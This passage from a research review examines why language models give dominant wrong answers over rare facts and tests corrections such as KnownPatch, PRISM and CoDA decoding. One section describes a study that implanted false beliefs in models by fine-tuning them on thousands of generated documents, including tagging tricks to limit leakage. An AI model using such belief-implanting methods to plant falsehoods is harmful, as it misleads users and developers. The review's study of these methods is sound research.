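Accuracy fell by half or more in every case, but by at most about three points on the other attributes, for which the training data still contained familiar people. On real questions based on Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on real facts, and they confirmed their main findings on other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

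The damage depended heavily on what else was in the training data. When the researchers kept some examples of familiar people for the affected attribute, accuracy fell slowly until unknown people made up most of the examples. When they removed those familiar examples, even a few unknown people did severe damage. Developers who fine-tune a model only on rare facts of one type would also be training without familiar examples.

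Attention to the person's name fell along with accuracy, as Ghosal and colleagues would predict. To test whether this caused the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy, which supports a causal role for attention. But on the real questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further than without it, so attention to the name cannot be the whole explanation.

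The researchers also tested how the damage spread to other questions. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then varied the wording and meaning.

| Test question | Tokens shared with the training question | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 18.8% |
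| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 5.9% |

The damage was much more closely related to similarity in wording than to similarity in meaning. A question about whether the birth year is even, for instance, counts as similar in wording but different in meaning. Contrastive pairs share nearly all their words, so training on only the singer question could easily disturb the answer to the leader question. The training data should therefore include both.

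Dang and colleagues propose a simple fix called KnownPatch, which adds familiar facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data and the rest was unknown facts, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the added facts did not cover, which suggests that it restores a general tendency to use the name.

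These scores measure recall of old facts, not whether the model kept the new ones. It may not have learned many, since the researchers made three passes through the data in the main experiments but 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the unknown facts. KnownPatch is therefore promising for bringing out stored facts, but there is less reason to think it helps teach overshadowed ones. The researchers also graded answers only as right or wrong, so the results do not show whether the model attributed one person's details to another.

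### Learning doubtful facts less confidently

Fine-tuning examples often contain statements that the model has little basis for, and ordinary training pushes it to repeat them with confidence. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, try to prevent this. Their method works as follows:

1. It splits the example answers into simple factual statements and gives each sentence a risk score, from 0 for well supported to 1 for unsupported. A sentence that depends on a riskier one takes on the higher score.
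2. For each token in a factual statement, it checks whether the model already ranks that token first.
3. It calculates whether the token would still rank first if its probability were multiplied by one minus the risk and the other tokens shared the remainder in proportion.
4. If the token passes both checks, an extra term in the loss lowers its probability. The term is larger for riskier statements.

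Suppose the risk is 0.5, the token has a probability of 0.9 and its closest competitor has 0.05. The calculation gives 0.45 for the token and 0.275 for the competitor, so the method applies the correction. If the initial probabilities are 0.6 and 0.35, the calculation gives 0.30 and about 0.61, so the method makes no correction. PRISM therefore tends not to correct a token when a competitor has a similar probability, although these cases include some of those where overshadowing is most likely.

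Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on chat data and averaged each model's scores on three factual tests. Their method raised the average from 74.0 with ordinary fine-tuning to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. It beat the better of two competing methods by 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5 points, respectively.

These results provide little evidence about rare facts stored in a model. One of the tests, PopQA, has questions about obscure subjects, and Qwen3-8B improved on it from 54.9% to 60.8%. But each question came with five retrieved passages, so the model did not have to rely on memory. The third test measured whether answers agreed with a supplied text.

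The improvement for Qwen3-4B is also fragile. Xu and colleagues tried four strengths for the extra term, which gave factual averages of 73.7, 74.5, 73.8 and 74.1, compared with 74.0 without the term. The largest gain was 0.5 points, the only other gain was 0.1, and the tables give no margins of error.

### Rare and common biomedical codes

Rare facts may be harder to learn in fine-tuning too, so the facts that most need help may benefit least. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) provide some evidence for this in *From Memorization to Generalization*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match biomedical terms with their standard identifiers in three vocabularies. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) covers signs of disease, the Gene Ontology (GO) here covers parts of the cell, and the third vocabulary links proteins to gene symbols. The training data for each vocabulary contained 200 terms,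 with five wordings of every question, and the model made 20 passes through the data.

The next table shows the results for the trained terms when the model had to supply the identifier. The average number of mentions in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, is an estimate of how often the model saw each identifier in pretraining.

| Vocabulary | Average mentions of an identifier | Correct before | Correct after | Share of initial errors corrected |
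|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO | 1.1 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3% |
| GO | 17 | 2.5% | 79.5% | 79% |
| Gene symbols | 1,860 | 71.0% | 93.5% | 83% |

The largest gain was for GO, the vocabulary of intermediate frequency, because the model already knew most of the gene symbols. But the share of initial errors that fine-tuning corrected rose with frequency. This was also true when the model had to name the term from its identifier, where fine-tuning corrected none of the errors for HPO, 33% for GO and 65% for gene symbols.

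These vocabularies differ in more than frequency. Gene symbols often resemble the protein's name, as with TP53 for "tumor protein p53", which probably made them easier to learn. HPO and GO both use arbitrary numbers, so comparing those two gives better evidence that frequency matters. But nobody varied the frequency of a given identifier. Pericharla and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 100 passes improved recall of difficult HPO terms, so rare codes may be learnable, but slowly.

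Fine-tuning did little for terms that were not in the training data, except for gene symbols. When the model was asked which protein matches a gene symbol, fine-tuning changed its answers from wrong to right for 13.9% of unseen pairs and from right to wrong for 6.0%, a net gain of 7.9 percentage points.

The study did not examine which wrong codes the model gave. Doing so would be a useful test of overshadowing, because HPO codes share most of their characters (tremor is HP:0001337 and ataxia is HP:0001251), so a model could easily give the code of a more common sign.

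### Taught facts that appear in the wrong place

Developers can overcome slow learning with enough training text, but the new fact may then appear in answers where it does not belong. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested ways to make models adopt false facts, such as the claim that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens) that treated it as true, and usually fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. Models typically adopted a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Facts that the original model rated as unlikely were harder to teach, which suggests that an overshadowed fact with a strong competitor may also need a lot of text.

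Paraphrases of one description were enough for the model to repeat a fact when asked directly, but it needed more varied documents to use the fact in related tasks. Similarly, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that varied documents teach facts better than lists.

However, the models also brought up the taught facts without good reason. One learned a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, was approved. It then cited Relyvrio as an example when asked how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, and mentioned it in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. Models trained only on the generated documents made such needless references much more often than the original model.

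Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. They mixed in one ordinary web document for every generated one, so the model also trained on other subjects. They also put a short tag at the start of each generated document and excluded the tag from the loss. The model learned to write about the fact after seeing the tag but did not learn to produce the tag, so it was less likely to bring up the fact elsewhere. Together, the two measures reduced unwanted mentions, especially in answers to distantly related questions, but did not eliminate them. Using fewer documents also helped, but it weakened the model's belief in the fact.

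In overshadowing terms, the training creates a new dominant fact. Thousands of documents connect drug approval and neurological disease with Relyvrio, while few or none in the fine-tuning data connect them with other drugs. The shared context then predicts Relyvrio regardless of the rest of the question. Similarly, a model trained on 40,000 documents about Hyon Song Wol might name her when asked for a famous leader or athlete in North Korea. Slocum and colleagues counted mentions of the taught subject but not wrong answers to questions about competing subjects, so they did not measure how often the taught subject displaces the correct answer.

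### The missing trial of contrastive pairs

Training on both halves of a contrastive pair should make such a reversal less likely, because training on each half penalises the other's answer. But none of the trials described here fine-tuned a model on easily confused pairs and then measured R, or confusion between the two facts, on held-out pairs. Kaplan and colleagues came closest when they varied how much new names resembled real ones, but they measured forgetting.

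A fine-tuning trial would have to test pairs whose facts the model had already stored. Training on the North Korea questions might teach a model to give weight to the word "singer", but it cannot teach the name of a singer from another country. If performance improved only on the trained pairs, the model would have just memorised the answers.

The researchers would also need to report accuracy on both questions in each pair, because a model that answered "Hyon Song Wol" to both would avoid the dominant answer but get the leader question wrong.

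### Training a model to decline

Training a model to decline questions looks easier than teaching it every rare fact, since the model only has to recognise that it may be wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues tested this approach on associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers based on strong learned associations with the subject, and on unassociated ones. They trained one version of the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated ones. Both versions also trained on 1,000 correctly answered questions with their original answers. The tests used 200 new questions of each type.

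Training Llama-3-8B on unassociated hallucinations worked well for new questions of that type, and the model refused 82% of them. After training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type and 23.5% of questions of the unassociated type.

According to the researchers, the difference arises because associated hallucinations resemble correct answers inside the network. Unassociated hallucinations resemble one another instead, so the model can learn to refuse when it detects a single shared pattern.

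Training on unassociated hallucinations also made the model refuse 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations, so it was no more likely to refuse those than the ones it had answered correctly.

Overshadowed questions could be even harder to decline selectively. To refuse the singer question but still answer the leader question, the model would have to use the word "singer", which it neglects. If it learned to use that word, it might also recall the right name. Otherwise, it could avoid the error only by refusing both questions, including the one it answers correctly.

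In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. Refusing enough questions to reduce its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share was still about 28%. The best detector that Cheang and colleagues tested on Llama's associated hallucinations had an AUROC of only 0.69, so using refusals to avoid such errors could mean withholding at least as large a share of correct answers as in the 0.71 simulation.

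Yona and colleagues recommend training models to express uncertainty instead of refusing, so that users still get a doubtful answer, presented as a guess. This could help when the dominant answer is only slightly more probable than the correct one. It would not help when the model is confident in an overshadowing error, because there would be no uncertainty to express. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and see better knowledge as the only remedy.

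## Trials of corrections made while the model answers

Removing a word from the prompt can reveal an overshadowing error even when the model is confident in its answer. If a model names Kim Jong Un whether or not the prompt contains "singer", that word has little effect on the answer. CoDA and related methods use such comparisons to change the answer as the model produces it, without further training.

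Two other corrections have narrower uses. Huang and colleagues needed the right answer to decide which parts of a network to prune, and the correction for popular options needs a list of possible answers.

### How CoDA chooses an answer

Zhang and colleagues introduced CoDA, short for "Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge", in their 2025 paper. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, X, and list every candidate for the next token that is at least 1% as probable as the top candidate.
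2. Mask one token of the prompt to make a second prompt, X′. Run the model on X′ and list its candidates by the same rule.
3. For each candidate y on both lists, calculate log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′). A difference near zero means that the masked token hardly affected this candidate. A negative difference means that the candidate was more probable without the masked token.
4. Combine the results into an indicator of whether the masked token is overshadowed. If it isn't, mask the next token instead and repeat.
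5. Once the indicator picks out a token, score the candidates on both lists by the difference from step 3.
6. Some candidates, called escaping tokens, appear only on the list for the full prompt. Score each of them as log p(y | X) minus the lowest log p(y′ | X′) among the candidates y′ with a negative difference.
7. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

The next table applies the scoring rules to the question about a famous singer in North Korea. The probabilities are invented, and all other candidates are too improbable to appear on either list.

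| Candidate | Probability with the full prompt | Probability with "singer" masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Second wrong name | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.41 |
| Right name | 0.05 | 0.001 | +0.51 |

Without a correction, the model would give the wrong name, which is ten times as probable as the right one. The right name is an escaping token because its probability with the masked prompt, 0.001, is below the cutoff of 0.007. Its score is log 0.05 − log 0.03, or 0.51, so CoDA chooses it.

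This success depends on the second wrong name, which supplies the 0.03. If that name were not on the lists, the lowest value would be log 0.70. The right name would then score log 0.05 − log 0.70, or −2.64, and lose to the remaining wrong name's −0.34, even though neither name's probabilities had changed. Ordinary subtraction would give the right name log 0.05 − log 0.001, or 3.91, which would win in both cases. Zhang and colleagues treat escaping tokens separately to keep the adjustments for the two groups in proportion, but the rule can penalise the candidate that the method is meant to promote.

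The indicator in step 4 is also a problem. It is the sum of the negative differences plus the scores of the escaping tokens, or about −0.2 in the example. In both the preprint and the published version, a negative value means the model is generalising properly and a positive value means the masked token is overshadowed. By that rule, CoDA would detect no problem with "singer" and would leave the wrong answer in place.

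The stated sign is probably reversed. An escaping token is evidence that the masked word affects the answer, so it should count against overshadowing. Under the stated rule, it instead moves the indicator towards the value said to signal overshadowing. The preprint describes the extra term as showing whether the escaping effect outweighs the overshadowing effect, which also implies the opposite reading. The published version omits that description but keeps the rule. The reported results may come from code that doesn't follow the rule as stated.

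Reversing the sign would not solve every problem. If the model ignores "singer" completely, the two sets of probabilities are identical. The indicator and every candidate's score are then zero, so the method cannot choose between candidates. CoDA can only amplify an influence that already exists. Masking a redundant word such as "a" also changes little, so a small difference alone does not show which word the model has wrongly neglected.

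### Self-contrastive decoding, the 2024 version

The 2024 paper used an earlier form of the method, called self-contrastive decoding, which deletes each token instead of masking it. Escaping tokens lower its overshadowing score, the reverse of CoDA. (The formula has a sign problem of its own. It is supposed to give zero for candidates that the deleted word made more probable, but as printed it gives positive values for exactly those candidates.)

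The earlier method also scores escaping tokens differently and never gives them a score below zero. In the invented example, the right name would score 0, higher than both wrong names. It would still score higher than the first wrong name if the second were absent. But any other escaping token would also score 0 and tie with the right name.

The next table shows some of the relative hallucination rates that Zhang and colleagues measured before and after the correction, in percent.

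| Model and task | 10:1, before | 10:1, after | 100:1, before | 100:1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, random facts | 56.3 | 38.5 | 96.1 | 82.6 |
| Phi-2, random facts | 37.6 | 24.8 | 47.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, time | 45.7 | 32.3 | 70.5 | 52.4 |
| Phi-2, time | 23.1 | 14.0 | 50.1 | 37.4 |

The paper's headline reductions of 11.2% to 39.4% are relative. The largest, for Phi-2 on the time task, was a drop of only 9.1 percentage points. On random facts, the relative reduction for Llama-2-7B shrank from 32% at an imbalance of 10:1 to 14% at 100:1, and Phi-2 showed a similar decline. This pattern would be expected if the distinguishing tokens lose influence as the imbalance grows, leaving less for the method to amplify. The rates also do not show how many of the remaining answers were correct.

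### Predicting the error before the answer

Both versions can also serve as a warning, since the comparison happens before the model writes its answer. The 2024 paper scores these warnings by F1, which combines the share of warnings that were justified with the share of errors the method caught. The scores ranged from 42% to 84%.

Those figures are less impressive where errors are very common. On the Celebrity question set, the models hallucinated 81–86% of the time and the method's F1 was 64–74%. If those rates are shares of all answers, a program that always warned would have scored 89–93%. The method did better against this baseline where errors were rarer. For Phi-2 on the time task at 10:1, its F1 was 58.6%, compared with about 38% for constant warnings.

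Zhang and colleagues report that CoDA predicted hallucinations with an accuracy of 18% to 53%, depending on the model and the test. Asking the model beforehand whether it was confident in its answer scored between 0% and 5.3%. The researchers do not define accuracy here. If it means the share of all yes-or-no predictions that were right, most of these results are worse than tossing a coin. It could instead mean the share of hallucinations that the method caught, but then readers would also need to know how often it gave false alarms. Either way, a developer could not rely on these warnings to decide which answers to withhold.

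### CoDA's results and what the tests measure

The main trials of CoDA used three collections of questions. MemoTrap has three tasks besides the proverbs with unusual endings: translating proverbs, avoiding hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions about the history of science. Zhang and colleagues shortened each altered passage in NQ-Swap to the sentence containing the replacement, which leaves the model less text to search.

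The third collection is their own Overshadow dataset, from which they used the time task and the random facts. They compared CoDA with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and with four other methods:

- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step.
- Self-reflection gives the model several of its own answers and asks it to write a better one.
- Self-consistency asks the model to choose the answer that agrees best with the others.
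- DoLa compares the predictions of the network's last layer with those of earlier layers.

The table shows the percentage of answers from Llama-2-7B-chat that exactly matched the expected text.

| Method | MemoTrap proverbs | NQ-Swap | Time | Random facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 28.8 | 8.5 | 41.4 | 20.8 |
| Chain of thought | 30.1 | 19.2 | 40.4 | – |
| Self-reflection | 34.7 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 23.8 |
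| Self-consistency | 27.6 | 9.4 | 40.2 | 16.4 |
| DoLa | 32.5 | 13.8 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| CoDA | 41.9 | 26.8 | 65.0 | 46.8 |

CoDA had the best score on every test, including the other three MemoTrap tasks, and the results for Mistral-7B were similar. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' published paper gives the improvements as 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3%. These are percentage points, and each is the largest gain on its dataset. The first is for Mistral on random facts, where its score rose from 21.6% to 49.5%. The others are for Llama on proverbs and on NQ-Swap. Even after the correction, Llama got nearly three-quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong.

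The gains on the Overshadow tasks are more relevant than those on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, which mostly measure how well a model follows the prompt, not how well it recalls rare facts.

The preprint includes a test, omitted from the published version, that is closer to everyday factual questions. When Llama-2-7B answered without a supplied passage, CoDA raised its accuracy from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Swap, and from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. These sets were not chosen for overshadowing, so a large gain was unlikely, but the small gains suggest that CoDA does little for ordinary recall.

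The same test also measured side effects. Accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and from 75.6% to 73.8% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 56.5% on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. The losses are small, but a developer who left the correction on for every question would incur them on many questions that needed no correction.

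Some of CoDA's benefit may not depend on finding the overshadowed word. DoLa masks nothing, yet it achieved about half of CoDA's gain on the time task. Zhang and colleagues also tried masking the named entities picked out by four language-processing tools. On the proverbs, these versions scored between 38.6% and 43.5%, close to the 41.9% from masking each token in turn, even though the word that matters in a request to end a proverb with "thoughts" is not a named entity. The researchers could have measured how much the choice of word contributes by masking a random token and applying the same subtraction.

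Testing each token also takes a lot of computation. A seven-token prompt needs up to seven extra runs for CoDA to find the token to contrast, and a page-long prompt could need hundreds.

### Prompting

Prompting is easier to apply, but it helped mainly on NQ-Swap, where chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled Llama's score, from 8.5% to 19.2%. On the time task, chain-of-thought slightly lowered both models' scores, as expected, because a model cannot reason its way from an invented event to a randomly assigned year. Self-consistency, which chooses the answer that agrees with most of the others, lowered both models' accuracy on random facts. It tends to preserve the error when most of a model's answers contain the dominant name.

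The 2024 paper tested more direct instructions. On the Celebrity questions, Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate was 82.7% with an ordinary prompt, 81.4% with added instructions to satisfy every condition and 79.2% with chain of thought. Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt raised the rate to 83.3%. Across all the tests, repetition was unreliable, helping in some cases and hurting in others.

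Shortening the rest of the prompt might work better, since a long shared context is supposed to make overshadowing worse. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when placed in the box. When the question was short, the model gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When the prompt listed the contents of the box at length, it answered 50%, as in the familiar version. This is a single example, and nobody seems to have tested shortening on a larger set of questions.

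### Newer models and models that reason

Newer models score much higher on NQ-Swap without a correction. Llama-2-7B scored 8.5%, while in a June 2026 study Llama-3-8B scored 60.6% and Llama-3-70B scored 76.1%. The studies may have used different prompts and passages, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the original problem seems to have disappeared without any special decoding.

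No published trial appears to have applied CoDA to a model that reasons at length before answering. One difficulty is that if the model writes in its reasoning that the user wants a singer, masking "singer" in the prompt no longer removes the word from the model's context. The software would also have to run the masked prompt alongside thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) avoids some of this computation by applying a contrast only at tokens where the model is uncertain, so it would probably miss an overshadowing error that the model makes with confidence.

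The nearest recent evidence comes from models answering without extended reasoning. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested contrastive methods on four sizes of Qwen3 with its thinking mode switched off, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One of these methods, context-aware decoding, compares the full prompt with the question alone. It scores each candidate as

log p(y | X) + γ [log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)],

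where γ sets the strength of the contrast. Unlike CoDA, it keeps the original probability in the score. Applied to the invented singer example with γ = 1, the formula gives the right name +0.92 and the wrong name −1.03, and the second wrong name makes no difference. As γ grows, the contrast matters more and more, until the ranking depends on the difference alone. CoDA's rule for ordinary candidates is therefore equivalent to a contrast of unlimited strength, restrained only by the cutoff that removes improbable tokens.

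A strong contrast can turn correct answers into wrong ones. In tests by Lee and colleagues, context-aware decoding raised the average score on NQ-Swap from 56.9 to 62.4, but lowered it from 76.0 to 72.5 when the same questions came with their original passages. Across three sets of ordinary passages, it made 7.1% of the models' otherwise correct answers wrong and lowered scores by an average of 2.1 points. That loss grew to 7.7 points when the researchers doubled the strength of the contrast.

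Lee and colleagues reduced the damage by contrasting two parts of the prompt separately. In one comparison they replaced the instruction to use the passage with its opposite, and in the other they replaced the passage with an unrelated one. Replacing the passage typically changed the models' predictions 22 times as much, so they gave that contrast a strength of 0.5 and the instruction contrast a strength of 1. The combined method scored 64.9 on NQ-Swap and 76.3 with the original passages, and it made 3.7% of previously correct answers wrong. CoDA applies the same full subtraction whichever word it masks, so separate strengths might help there too. But all of these tests supplied the answer in a passage, so the model did not have to recall a rare fact.

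### Orthogonalization

Another approach changes the model's internal signals instead of its final probabilities. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, start from the idea that hallucinations arise when some attention heads add information unrelated to the context. At each of the middle and later layers, their method treats the incoming vector as a summary of the context so far. It splits each head's output into a part along this vector and a part at right angles to it. If the right-angle part makes up an unusually large share of a head's output compared with the other heads in the layer, the method reduces that part. The method needs only one run of the model, so it takes less computation than contrastive decoding.

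The results were modest on the two tests Zhang and colleagues had used. The figures below are average accuracy across the MemoTrap tasks and the exact-match rate on NQ-Swap, both in percent.

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Orthogonalization | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MemoTrap | 65.9 | 67.1 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, MemoTrap | 68.5 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 63.0 | 74.2 |
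| Llama-3-70B, NQ-Swap | 76.1 | 75.3 | 84.7 |

Context-aware decoding was the best method on NQ-Swap by a wide margin, but orthogonalization did better on other tasks. For Llama-3-70B, orthogonalization raised accuracy on closed-book questions (those asked without a passage) from 40.1% to 43.6% on Natural Questions and from 74.8% to 76.1% on TriviaQA. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the settings to suit each kind of task, which a developer could not easily do for a chatbot that receives every kind of question.

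This method may also be poorly suited to overshadowing. A head that carries information from "singer" may have to add something new to a representation dominated by North Korea and fame. That contribution could lie largely at right angles to the existing vector, and the method might weaken it. A test on the Overshadow dataset would show whether this happens, but Zhao and colleagues did not run one.

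Chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions from 11.8% to 20.2% when no passages were supplied, and adding orthogonalization brought it to 21.1%. Step-by-step reasoning evidently helps newer models answer some questions from memory, though part of the gain probably comes from combining facts correctly rather than recalling them.

### Which errors these methods can correct

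In October 2026, Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, not including CoDA, and sorted the errors into three categories. Semantic illusions are errors that at least one rewording or setting corrects, while confabulations persist under all of them. The third category, expressed uncertainty, covers questions that the model never answers correctly but for which it expresses uncertainty at least once. They do not regard these as hallucinations.

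Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B closed-book questions. Of the wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Seven methods that rely on measures of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that work during decoding or check the answer afterwards corrected almost none of the confabulations, while methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20%.

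Rewording a question several times gives a rough idea of when a decoding method could repair an overshadowing error. If the correct answer appears under some other wording, the model has stored it in a usable form, and a small change to the prompt or the decoding may be enough. If the model gives the dominant answer every time, supplying outside knowledge is a better choice. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings give fairly stable labels, so a developer could run this check before trying a more elaborate method.

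They also let the models say "I don't know". The share of confabulations among the errors fell from 36% to 4%, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed. However, a question counts as uncertain if the model admits doubt under even one of the many wordings and settings, so a user who asks only once could still get a confident wrong answer.

### Retrieval and pages about the wrong person

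A system with retrieval searches a collection of documents, or the web, and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model can read the rare fact instead of recalling it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, supplying a passage raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 29.0% to 69.7% and Llama-3-70B's from 40.1% to 71.1%. The smaller model with a passage did far better than the larger one without. No decoding method produced a gain nearly this large on closed-book questions.

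Retrieval doesn't remove the competition between facts, because a model can still give its memorised answer. The added text also helps only if it contains the missing fact.

The opposite failure occurs when the model knows the right answer but follows a misleading passage. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. They first asked each model about a fact in three wordings, without a passage. If the model was right every time, they asked again with a passage that supported a different answer. With existing contrastive methods, fewer than 6% of the answers were still correct.

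The arithmetic of contrastive decoding explains why these methods do so badly. Suppose a model answering from memory favours the right name over a wrong one by 4 to 1, but adding the passage shifts the odds to 4 to 1 for the wrong name. Context-aware decoding with γ = 1 squares the odds with the passage and divides them by the odds without it, which gives 64 to 1 for the wrong name. The method amplifies the passage's influence whether it helps or harms the answer.

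Jiang and colleagues propose a method that chooses at each token whether to favour the passage or the model's memory. If the model's top candidate is more probable with the passage than without it, the method strengthens the passage's influence. Otherwise, it gives memory more weight. With misleading passages, this raised the share of correct answers to only 16% to 33%, depending on the model. It did not make the models worse at using correct passages.

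A page about a different person or place with the same name could be even harder for the model to disregard. Everything on the page could be true, so checking its reliability would not reveal the problem. The page may also give a clear answer that makes the model more confident, and the method of Jiang and colleagues would then increase the page's influence. They tested misleading passages that supported the wrong answer through a substituted name, but did not test accurate pages about namesakes.

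A contrastive method that favoured retrieved pages would probably have worsened the errors in Żatuchin's study of web search, where information from pages about Warsaw, Indiana, appeared in answers about the Polish capital. Asking the user which city they mean avoids the error. A system could also compare the dates, places and occupations on a page with those in the question before using the page. Chen and Zhang's study of historical names suggests that current models can make such comparisons when given the details, but a trial would also have to include pages that lack those details, where only the name may match.
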